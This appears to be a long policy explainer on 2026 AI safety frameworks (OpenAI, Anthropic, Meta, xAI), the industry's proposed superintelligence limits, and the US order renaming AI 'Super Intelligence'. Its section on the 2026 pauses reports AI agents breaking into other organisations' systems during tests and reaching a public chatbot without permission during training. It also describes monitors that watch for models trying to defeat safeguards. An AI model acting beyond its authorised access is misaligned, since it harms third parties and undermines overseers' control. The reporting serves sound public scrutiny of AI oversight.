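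Part of Microsoft's promise depends on a new meaning of "superintelligence". Suleyman's main example is a system that solved 85% of a medical journal's hardest diagnostic cases, while human doctors solved at most about 20%. A system that only diagnoses patients is superhuman but narrow, like the chess engine Stockfish, so most definitions would not count it as superintelligence. Microsoft could keep its promise by never building what Suleyman himself defines as superintelligence. But he doesn't specify how much autonomy is too much, and an outsider would struggle to tell when Microsoft had broken its promise.

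### The promise made in Seoul

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a framework stating the thresholds at which severe risks from a model would be "intolerable" unless adequately reduced. Each also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

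The second half of the promise is strict, but its effect depends on the thresholds, which the first half lets each company choose. Suppose one company considers a 1% chance of a catastrophic cyberattack intolerable and another accepts anything below 10%. If a model had a 5% chance, the first company would have to stop and the second could continue, without either breaking its promise. The commitments are voluntary, and they give no outside body the power to reject a threshold as too lax.

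The companies' triggers vary, but none is superintelligence. In its February 2025 framework, Meta promised to stop developing a model if the model would uniquely enable a catastrophic cyber, chemical or biological attack and Meta could not reduce the risk. Microsoft's framework of the same month covers weapons, cyberattacks and advanced autonomy, and requires a pause if the company cannot sufficiently reduce a risk. Google DeepMind's September 2025 version uses "critical capability levels", including some for manipulation and for AI research.

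xAI's framework of August 2025 relies more on test scores. A model had to answer fewer than one in twenty restricted requests about weapons, and lie less than half the time on a test of honesty. Anyone with the test could check these figures, which is a real advantage over a phrase like "uniquely enable". But the first score measures how often a model refuses to help, so a very dangerous model would pass if it refused reliably. On the second, a model that lied 49% of the time would pass.

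### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

The current public version of OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025. The word "superintelligence" does not appear in the main text of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The company looks instead for capabilities that could lead to "severe harm", meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks three areas, each with two levels:

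| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | helps a novice create a known threat | helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological one without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful security flaws | finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems, or plans and executes new kinds of attack from a general goal |
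| AI self-improvement | helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would | fully automates AI research |

OpenAI can still release a model rated High, but it must protect the model against theft during development and, for biology and cybersecurity, add safeguards against misuse before release. In cybersecurity, OpenAI must also guard against the model's own misbehaviour before using it on a large scale inside the company. For self-improvement, the only specific requirement at High is security.

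At the Critical level, OpenAI's 2025 framework requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard, even if it never intends to release the model. Read literally, "specified" would let OpenAI end the halt by writing down an adequate standard. Other passages partly close that gap by requiring safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development. The framework does not describe the Critical standard, and OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

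Critical self-improvement is the part of the framework closest to superintelligence. OpenAI defines it in two ways, and either is enough:

- A model is a "superhuman research-scientist agent". OpenAI calls this the leading indicator.
- A model causes a generational improvement in AI in a fifth of the time that equal progress took in 2024, and does so for several months. OpenAI calls this the lagging indicator.

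OpenAI's example of a generational improvement is the step from its model o1 to o3, sped up to four weeks. That is a fifth of the time such a step took in 2024, which was therefore about twenty weeks. At the faster rate, OpenAI would take three such steps in three months instead of more than a year. If OpenAI relied on this test alone, it would halt only after most of the acceleration it feared had happened. The leading indicator could give an earlier warning, but OpenAI does not define "superhuman" or name the research tasks it would use to test for it.

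By mid-August 2026, the median OpenAI researcher was spending more than $600 a day on computing for AI agents, and one at the 90th percentile more than $7,000, Fortune (2026) reported. Spending on that scale makes a High rating plausible but doesn't prove one, because the threshold depends on how much the agents help and requires them to help every researcher. The gap in spending suggests that they help some researchers more than others.

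METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. It attributed much of the acceleration to help from AI. A doubling is well short of OpenAI's fivefold standard, though the two figures have different baselines and METR counted progress on only one kind of task.

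In OpenAI's framework, no test result triggers a halt or a safeguard by itself. The decision goes through four steps:

1. Staff run automated tests, for which they have set scores in advance that suggest a model may have crossed a threshold.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, reads the results. It can decide that the model has crossed the threshold, decide that it hasn't, or ask for deeper tests.
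3. If the model has crossed, the group judges whether the planned safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk.
4. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the group's recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

The tests are meant to find the most a model can do. Staff test a version that almost never refuses a request and give it the best software tools they have, because a determined criminal might get around the refusals and add tools. OpenAI treats even this result as a lower bound, since someone may later find a better way to use the same model.

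### Threshold or decision? The cases of 2026

Under earlier versions of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic pledged to pause if its safeguards were inadequate for the models it was developing. It dropped that pledge in February 2026 with version 3.0. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

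Whether Anthropic had to pause therefore came to depend on its competitors as well as its own model. Anthropic can test its own model but not its rivals' unreleased ones, so it has to guess how far ahead it is. Amodei wrote in November that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, WPXI reported. If a few months is not a significant lead, the new condition would seldom require a pause.

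In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers during tests, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued that the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face must have reached the Critical level. If it hadn't, he told Fortune (2026), the company needed to explain "how this threshold works". OpenAI had been treating its newest model, GPT-5.6, as High under its safety framework.

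The wording of the threshold allows either answer. One attack on one company does not show that a model can exploit flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems. An expert quoted by Fortune thought OpenAI might want to see a more serious flaw, such as one that gives an attacker deep control of an operating system. The second route to Critical, which covers a model that plans and executes a new kind of attack from a general goal, is closer to what happened. The framework still leaves OpenAI to judge whether the method was new and whether Hugging Face was well defended.

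On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in an upcoming model, Astra. The written threshold led the company to act before it was sure that Astra had crossed it. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access. OpenAI's framework requires extra safeguards even for models that the company only forecasts will reach Critical.

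OpenAI decided separately on the wider pause that followed. It disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task. OpenAI was also keeping its largest planned run on hold. It gave two reasons, the Hugging Face attack and the early evidence about Astra. Only the second reason comes from the framework. The 2025 text has no rule that stops training after an incident, and OpenAI concluded that it needed an approach that went beyond the framework.

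In Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice-president of research and safety, said staff would have to wait for "as long as it takes" to bring training runs up to the new requirements before resuming the paused work. A pause that ends when the work meets a standard puts more pressure on a company to improve its safeguards than one that ends on a fixed date. It also lets whoever sets the standard control how long the pause lasts.

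OpenAI's new monitoring system added a trigger based on a model's behaviour. While a model works, automated detectors check for signs of unauthorised access, data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. They don't have to agree first on how capable the model is. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing it uses to run the monitored models, so a company under pressure to cut costs could be tempted to monitor less.

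On 1 September OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity, making it the first model to reach that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that, with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released Astra two days later. Its *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra "the most capable model we have ever broadly deployed".

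The release of Astra shows that OpenAI can still release a Critical model if it considers the safeguards adequate, so Critical is not a red line. OpenAI had trained Astra to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably and added monitoring that could stop unauthorised activity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). It acknowledged that the limits would also prevent some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to fix their own weaknesses. Reaching the threshold meant that Astra needed stronger protection, and OpenAI's leaders then had to decide whether that protection was strong enough.

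Later in September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), TechCrunch linked the pause to a series of security incidents, including one in which an agent reached a public chatbot service during a training task. Reaching a chatbot takes very little skill compared with hacking a well-defended bank. The incident was alarming because the agent acted without OpenAI's permission, and a threshold that measures ability would not detect that.

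The same problem arose with GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra. KTVU reported that OpenAI halted the rollout on 28 September after its own researchers raised safety concerns, and that the company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. GPT-6 Astra was already rated Critical, so greater cyber ability would not have moved its successor to a higher level. The framework could still have blocked the release if the Safety Advisory Group had judged the safeguards against misbehaviour inadequate. But the published accounts describe researchers' concerns and a company decision, and mention no written threshold.

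OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes separate protections for three stages. During research, staff contain models in isolated environments. During internal use, they test the models' alignment and monitor them closely. Before public release, they add safeguards against large-scale misuse. Separating the stages makes sense after a year in which agents caused trouble during tests and training, before any customer had used them.

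On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said that neither a security incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted the delay, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Anthropic had raised the safety and security standards it required before training and was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems.

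Anthropic was therefore pausing part of its work by choice, nine months after it dropped its pledge to pause. A defender of the February rewrite could argue that a company that takes safety seriously doesn't need a rigid rule. A critic could reply that Anthropic would have been just as free to train on schedule. Amodei promised to extend the delay if he was not satisfied by January. WPXI reported that he also wrote that the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He did not describe any evidence that would change his mind.

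### Why companies want thresholds they can change

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) described its rules as a "living document", and the company has since changed them substantially. The 2025 version dropped persuasion from the tracked areas, made self-improvement a separate area and removed the two lowest risk levels. By August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the framework again because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that largely dated from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

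There is a sound technical reason for this: people who write a threshold before seeing the models it will apply to may set it too high or too low. The High level for biology, for instance, compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021, and a drafter in 2030 may want a different baseline. OpenAI also could not have added the new monitoring rules after the July attack if nobody could change its framework.

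The companies' other reason is competition. If a careful company stops and a careless one continues, the careless one may reach the dangerous capability first, with weaker safeguards. OpenAI reserves the right to relax its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, but only if this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

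These conditions rule out the worst abuses, but they let the least careful company influence other companies' standards. Suppose three companies have strong, medium and weak safeguards. If the first two adopted a rule like OpenAI's, each could relax its safeguards until they were only slightly better than the third's. The requirement not to increase the overall risk is supposed to prevent this, but each company would judge for itself whether it had met it. A company might also reason that relaxing its safeguards slightly adds little risk when a dangerous model is already on sale.

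Critics mostly accept that thresholds need revision, but they object that the company a rule could halt also interprets, applies and rewrites that rule. The forum post *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that independent bodies should decide whether a model has crossed the red line. According to the post, OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.5 listed outside evaluators for biology and cybersecurity but none for self-improvement. The gap is hard to defend because OpenAI associates self-improvement with the risk of losing human control of AI.

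Another post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, praised the clearer structure of the 2025 version but concluded that it "isn't much of a commitment", because the sections on safeguards don't state how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work. The framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" a risk, so a team that demanded 99.9% confidence in a safeguard and a team that accepted 80% could both claim to have followed it.

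An outside evaluator would help with the first objection, but only if it had some power. OpenAI's framework lets the company seek independent testing when it considers this warranted, and leaves the decision with its leaders. Anthropic has promised evaluators access similar to an employee's, but the company could still overrule them, as it can an employee. Even the White House Accord that six AI companies signed in September 2026 is voluntary. A stronger arrangement would require a company to give notice before it weakened a threshold and to keep the old one in force for any model already in training. The company could still correct a mistaken threshold for later models, but it could not relax the threshold for a model that had already failed.

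Outside rules may already be making it harder for OpenAI to drop a risk it has chosen to cover. In May 2026 the company published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit new laws in California and the EU. It has risk tiers for harmful manipulation and loss of control, as well as cyberattacks and weapons. Manipulation is close to persuasion, which OpenAI had removed from its own tracked areas a year earlier. OpenAI (2026) says the older framework remains the foundation of its approach, but the company can't drop manipulation from the newer one as freely if a regulator expects to find it there.

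### A limit on superintelligence itself

On 30 November 2026, a few hours after Amodei announced Anthropic's delay, Altman and Brockman proposed a limit on superintelligence itself. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for shared industry standards with "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". Developers would also have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The proposal builds on an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, from eight days earlier, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

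OpenAI would allow superintelligence but restrict how far it could surpass people, whereas a ban would stop companies before they reached it. Altman explained in a post, reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), that systems "vastly beyond our understanding" may also be beyond human control. He and Brockman believe this could be true even of a perfectly aligned system. Altman wrote that society would soon have to decide how much smarter than people AI should become.

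Altman and Brockman also wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up humanity's control over its future. In 2023 they had warned mainly about how hard it would be to stop its development. Their new promise is the clearest in any of these statements, but it is conditional. A company confident that humanity would keep control could build superintelligence without breaking the promise, and OpenAI has not proposed that anyone else check whether such confidence is justified.

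For the thresholds, OpenAI favours a measure called perplexity, together with other tests. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities that the model gave to each of the N pieces that actually came next, then:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

A model that always gives the correct next piece of text a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. If the probability rises to one in five, perplexity falls to 5, so lower is better. Developers can calculate perplexity automatically during training, and it usually improves smoothly as models grow, which makes it attractive as a common scale.

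Perplexity is less useful for comparing AI with people. For years, language models have been better than humans at guessing the next piece of a text, including models that failed at simple reasoning. A perplexity of 5 therefore doesn't indicate whether a system is below human intelligence or far above it. According to InfoCom, Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity is also hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Comparison between laboratories is hard partly because companies divide text into pieces differently, and smaller pieces are generally easier to predict.

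InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, reported that OpenAI published its own perplexity scores as a first step towards a shared measure, but that they come from its internal code and outsiders cannot verify them. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits and what role governments would play. OpenAI suggests a more practical criterion for the first threshold: whether developers can still monitor what a model is doing. The company reports that monitoring has become harder as models have grown more capable.

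The limits could rise as confidence in safety techniques increases and human capabilities grow. But if people become more capable mainly by using AI, every better AI assistant could raise the limit for the next system. Genewein and colleagues set a cutoff date of 2010 for human tools, but OpenAI has not proposed one.

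## What changed when the US government renamed AI "Super Intelligence"?

On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered US federal agencies to call AI of every kind "Super Intelligence". They had been using the term for two months when OpenAI proposed a limit on superintelligence on 30 November. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *What's In A Name?* (2026), told companies that the order changes very little for now. It doesn't change any statute, impose any duty on private parties or carry a penalty. But readers of federal documents now have to work out whether "Super Intelligence" refers to a superhuman machine or to ordinary AI, such as a spam filter.

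### From a social media poll to an executive order

On 19 September Trump asked his Truth Social followers to choose between Superior Intelligence, Extreme Intelligence and Supreme Intelligence, according to IBTimes UK's *'The Path To Losing All 50 States'*. Three days later, in his speech to the UN General Assembly, he announced "Super Intelligence", which had not been on the list. He argued that the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", MeriTalk reported. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, used the new name at the UN Security Council the next day.

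The United States used the new name in diplomacy before any agency had to use it. On 25 September, after Trump's summit with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between the two countries, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement the next day called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The two names mean the same thing in Trump's usage, but in the older usage the American name suggests that the two governments agreed to discuss machines that surpass humanity, which is what supporters of a treaty on superintelligence want them to discuss.

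Most of the domestic changes came on 29 September. That morning Trump launched America.gov, a government portal with an AI chatbot, and told the audience "it's not artificial. It's very powerful", MeriTalk reported. He then discussed the risks of AI over lunch with nearly two dozen Silicon Valley leaders. He and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments. He signed the renaming order in the evening.

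On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Carter (2026) reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it and that its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), also lists the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission among its leaders. The Force has 120 days, or until about 1 February 2027, to report on the technology's risks and opportunities. It must first consult consumers, religious organisations and what Trump called "Super Intelligence Companies", among others. Thousands of companies fit that term in its new sense, but none yet does in the older sense, though several are trying to.

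### The order, section by section

The White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) is the order's official title, and Hindustan Times printed all four of its sections.

Section 1 justifies the change on the grounds that American scientists named the field seventy years ago and today's technologies "far exceed" what people then had in mind. The section makes it administration policy to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". The executive branch also "will not acknowledge" the old terms "in any applicable setting".

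That last phrase is the harshest in the order, but it appears only in the statement of policy. Section 2, which contains the instructions to agencies, does not repeat it or explain how an official would refuse to acknowledge a word. The policy applies only "to the maximum extent permitted by law", so if a statute entitled a company to a decision on a permit application, the agency would presumably still have to decide, even if the application used "AI" throughout.

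Section 2 requires agencies to use the new term in their letters, websites, reports, policy papers and public statements, and in any other executive-branch document that is not a statute. Agencies don't have to alter regulations, presidential actions, contracts, grants or historical documents that have already been issued. Trump's June 2026 order on vetting new models therefore keeps its title, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). A supplier that signed one federal contract in August and another in November could find the same software called "AI" in the first and "SI" in the second.

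Section 3 of the order defines Super Intelligence as artificial intelligence within the meaning of 15 U.S.C. 9401(3). That provision comes from a chapter on research policy, the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2024). It covers machine-based systems that pursue objectives set by people and make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. Such a system takes in information about its surroundings, automatically turns it into a model, and uses the model to work out options.

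An ordinary spam filter fits this description. People give it the objective of keeping junk out of an inbox. It compares each message with a model of what junk looks like, built from earlier messages. If the model gives a new message a 97% chance of being junk, the filter moves it to another folder, which is a decision affecting a virtual environment. A plain list of blocked addresses probably wouldn't count, because it has no model. But the statute sets no minimum level of ability, so a chess engine could also count as Super Intelligence.

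Sections 1 and 3 don't fit together well. Section 1 is about "frontier systems", which it describes as "not merely artificial intelligence" because of their abilities. Section 3 applies the new name to everything that was called artificial intelligence before, including software that has not improved in twenty years.

Section 4 is mostly standard wording. It gives nobody a right to sue over the order, so a citizen who finds "AI" on an agency's website can't ask a court to have it removed.

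### The definition that was due in November

Trump evidently regarded the borrowed definition as provisional. Section 3 also gave his science adviser 60 days to send him a new one for Congress to enact. The proposal had to assess whether the new definition should modify, expand or replace the statutory definition of artificial intelligence, include any matching changes to other statutes, and recommend any further executive action.

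The deadline fell on 28 November, IBTimes UK noted in *Brit Hume Slaps Down Trump's SI Mandate*. By early December there was no public sign that Kratsios had submitted a proposal, and no draft had appeared. The order does not require publication, so he may have submitted one privately.

The definition will be difficult to write because it must reflect the capabilities in section 1, and most of these are hard to measure, such as amplifying human ingenuity and unlocking new forms of creativity. Limiting "Super Intelligence" to the most capable models would leave agencies with no approved word for simpler software such as spam filters, but keeping the present scope would include plenty of software with none of those capabilities. The drafters could solve both problems by using "artificial intelligence" for the whole field and "superintelligence" for its most advanced systems, as most people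 did before September.

A new statutory definition could have much larger effects than the renaming. Arnold & Porter points out that only Congress can change the statute, but a broader or narrower definition could change which products fall under laws that rely on the current one. The president can act faster within the executive branch because Section 3 of the order lets him replace its definition by a later presidential action. "Super Intelligence" could then come to mean something different on agency websites while the law stayed the same.

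### The Accord's title and its duties

The White House Accord is about a page long. Its main title contains "Super Intelligence", but its subtitle is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", and its commitments concern frontier models that companies are training and deploying now. The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it. Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quotes its four layers of "controls and audits":

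1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also ensures that they don't hack into systems "in unintended ways".
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
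4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work, receives reports from the teams and auditors, and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

A company can take all of these steps without deciding whether any of its models is superintelligent. The steps would be the same if the document were titled "White House Accord on Frontier Models".

The Accord has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", but it creates no new regulatory requirements, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The Accord does say that "over time" it may make sense to turn the four layers into law.

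Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord also sets up no common government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. Each company can choose its own evaluator, so two companies could pass very different tests. The signatories promise to meet regularly to agree on standards, which might narrow the differences, but Crowell & Moring warns that those meetings could raise antitrust concerns.

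The four layers don't require companies to publish anything either. The auditors report to a committee of the company's own board. According to the Accord, the layers will give the public confidence that the technology is working as intended, but the public may never see the reports meant to justify that confidence. Requiring companies to publish even a short summary of each audit would let outsiders compare companies and notice when one stopped.

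The Accord could still have legal consequences. Arnold & Porter warns that a company that publicly promises audits and doesn't carry them out could face claims of deceptive practices, or action by the stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), if it misled investors. Customers might write the four layers into their contracts, and lawyers might cite them as evidence of what a reasonable company does. That could affect companies that never signed, since the text addresses "every company that is training and deploying frontier models". Few companies train such models, but Crowell & Moring notes that many more deploy them.

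### Swapping the definitions

The order and the Accord have only a phrase in common. The order does not mention the Accord, and its definition applies only to the order. Swapping the rival camps' definitions shows how much they differ.

Under the order's definition, the Statement on Superintelligence would ban developing spam filters until scientists broadly agreed it was safe and the public strongly supported it. The ban would also cover most of the AI tools the Statement praises.

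Conversely, if the Accord's four layers applied only to superintelligence in the Statement's sense, they might cover nothing, because experts do not generally agree that any such system exists. All six companies could sign the Accord and keep every promise in it while leaving every current model unmonitored and unaudited.

| Text | With the order's definition | With the Statement's definition |
|---|---|---|
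| Statement on Superintelligence | prohibits new spam filters | prohibits a future system, as intended |
| White House Accord, if its duties followed its title | requires a board committee to oversee spam filters | covers no system generally agreed to exist |
| Executive Order 14434 | renames all AI, as intended | renames nothing that agencies now use |

A text with its own definition, such as the Sanders and Casar bill, avoids this problem. It is more likely in speeches, headlines and titles, where writers rarely define their terms.

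### The case for the name, and the case against

The White House says the old name undersells the technology. "Artificial Intelligence" implies "simply imitating or automating human intelligence", according to a fact sheet that MeriTalk quotes, while the new name conveys what today's systems can do. This is partly right, because the most capable models now solve problems that no human had solved, and "imitation" describes that poorly. But the argument only supports a new name for those models, and the order renames all AI. Trump's complaint that "artificial" sounds fake is weaker, because in this field the word has always meant "made by people", as it does in "artificial light".

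The administration also has a political reason for the change, which Hindustan Times reports is meant to improve the public's increasingly negative view of AI. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 71% of respondents wanted stricter guardrails and 73% would oppose a new data centre in their community. A new name is unlikely to reassure people who worry that a nearby data centre will raise their electricity bills. The name has not caught on either. Crowell & Moring cites a poll in which 53% preferred "artificial intelligence" and 9% preferred "super intelligence".

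The main objection is that the term already had a meaning. Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, described the change as an attempt to rebrand AI with "an existing term of art". Tech Times UK's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' Rebrand Creates A Bigger AI Problem* (2026) also objects that the term already described hypothetical machines that exceed human capabilities across broad tasks.

The renaming matters most when somebody needs both meanings at once. Before September, a federal scientist could write "AI may lead to superintelligence". Under the order, the sentence becomes "SI may lead to superintelligence", and if she reads it aloud at a hearing, the audience hears that super intelligence may lead to superintelligence. The order replaces only "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI", so on a literal reading she may still write "artificial general intelligence" and "artificial superintelligence".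 That reading would have a strange result, because officials could then use the word "artificial" only for machines that don't exist yet.

The order defines its term, which many warnings about superintelligence do not, and a defender could add that words often change their meaning without much harm. That is a fair defense for lawyers and officials, who can look up section 9401(3). It is weaker for everyone else, who will see the phrase on a website or in a news report without a definition.

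### What lawyers advise

In *AI by any other name?*, Jennifer Dickey, a lawyer at the firm Dykema, advises companies to keep track of both names. She argues that a company doesn't need to ask whether every reference to AI should change. The harder task, she says, is handling two terms that sometimes cover the same systems and sometimes may not. State laws, private contracts and companies' internal policies still use "AI".

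Arnold & Porter advises companies to word proposals, filings and answers to agencies carefully because of the promise not to acknowledge the old terms. But a company citing an existing statute, regulation, contract or grant may want to keep that document's wording. Crowell & Moring expects government contractors to have to adapt as new contracts and requests for information use the new terms.

In a hypothetical case, a company sells fraud-detection software to a bank and a federal agency. The bank's contract requires the company to disclose any "AI", and it does. The agency then asks in a questionnaire whether the product contains "SI". The employee who fills it in has read about superintelligence in articles on human extinction, and answers no. Under the order's definition the answer should have been yes, so the company has given the agency false information. An entry in the company's glossary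 stating that "SI" in federal documents means AI under section 9401(3) would probably have prevented this.

Some contracts define AI by referring to the statute. If Congress changes the definition, the parties could disagree about whether their contract changes with it. They can avoid this dispute by specifying either the definition in force when they sign, which gives certainty, or the definition as Congress may later amend it, which keeps the contract in line with the law.

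The new term's abbreviation, SI, also causes trouble because scientists everywhere already use it for the International System of Units. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which is the US authority on that system, has posted a notice that it is updating its communications to use the new term, according to Arnold & Porter.

### Would the name become compulsory for companies?

So far the order binds only the executive branch, though Trump has talked as if it went further. On 8 October, according to Arnold & Porter, he posted that the White House considers anyone who says "Artificial Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY", but he mentioned no penalty. On 28 November he criticised the Fox News presenter Shannon Bream for using the old name and claimed that the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, "will soon be making that term mandatory".

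Trump did not say who would have to use the term "super intelligence". The SEC regulates companies that sell shares to the public and has no power over the terms news presenters use. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence' term* (2026) describes the agency's options. Its staff could issue guidance or question companies whose filings use the old name. One of its statutes lets it define terms and treat a similar term as misleading. A binding requirement would probably need a formal rule and an analysis of what the change would cost companies, and a company could challenge it in court as compelled speech under the First Amendment.

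The SEC had announced no such rule by 29 November, according to IBTimes UK. An appeals court ruled in 2015 that the agency could not force companies to use particular wording, and a former head of its investment management division doubts that it could enforce the name even using all its tools. The Atlantic reported both points, and the Russian site 72news summarised its report in *Трамп решил сделать термин «суперинтеллект» обязательным* (2026).

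A mandatory name would also fit poorly with the SEC's job of protecting investors from misleading statements. If a small software company had to tell shareholders that its products run on Super Intelligence, some might think it had built something extraordinary, and the company would have to explain that it had not.

### Use and confusion since September

Agencies have largely complied. 72news reports that the websites of the departments of Energy, Labor and Homeland Security mostly use the new term, with traces of the old one. The Pentagon has renamed its digital and AI office. A nominee to the SEC said "artificial intelligence" at his Senate hearing and then corrected himself. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI became SpaceXSI. The Food and Drug Administration adopted the name on 16 November but said that this imposed no new obligations on anyone who submits information to it, IBTimes UK reports. More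 agencies could usefully clarify whether the new name changes any obligations.

Some of the new titles are easy to misread. On 3 December the SEC's chief accountant published a statement on the responsible use of Super Intelligence in financial reporting, as Newsroom America reported in *SEC Chief Accountant Kurt Hohl Addresses Responsible Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). The context makes the meaning clear, since few readers will suppose that accountants are using a machine that surpasses all of humanity. The meaning is less clear in the name of a November SEC roundtable on data "in the age of super intelligence", which Newsroom America mentioned in *SEC Chairman Atkins Delivers Closing Remarks at Roundtable on Machine-Understandable Data* (2026). That phrase could plausibly refer to the present or to a future that the organisers expected.

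Some publications have already mixed up the terms. The summary above Dickey's article writes the new federal term as one word, "superintelligence", although the article itself spells it correctly. The Russian newspaper Kommersant, in *Трамп потребовал сделать термин «сверхинтеллект» обязательным к использованию* (2026), credited the computer scientist John McCarthy with proposing the term "superintelligence" in 1955. He and three colleagues had proposed "artificial intelligence", and Kommersant seems to have applied the new name retroactively. Translation makes such errors more likely because Russian newspapers render the American term as a single word that also means superintelligence, which loses the space and the capital letters.

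These are small errors, and nobody appears to have reported a lawsuit or a lost contract that depended on the name. But only two months have passed, and contract disputes usually take longer than that to reach a court.

Trump still sometimes says "AI", as he did in an interview in October, according to 72news. He also mixes the two meanings of "superintelligence". At a rally in Arizona that month, he told supporters that somebody needed to keep an eye on the technology because it could become "too super", as Kazpravda, a newspaper in Kazakhstan, reported in *Трамп высказался об использовании термина «сверхинтеллект»*. Under his order, even a spam filter is Super Intelligence, so the term does not depend on how capable a system is. His worry makes sense only if "super" describes capability, which is how the people asking for a ban use the word.

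## Which duties bind today's AI systems, and what triggers them?

Trump's renaming order did not change companies' legal duties. Those duties come mainly from the European Union, a few American states and China. They depend on what people use a system for, how much computing power went into it, how large its developer is, or what kind of service it provides, rather than on whether it is superintelligent. A company can usually establish these facts about an existing system.

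The word "superintelligence" does not appear in the definitions, bans or general-purpose model rules of the EU's AI Act, or in the definitions or main duties of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Illinois modelled its law on those two state laws. But these laws do address, in other ways, one of the campaigners' main fears, that people could lose control of an AI system.

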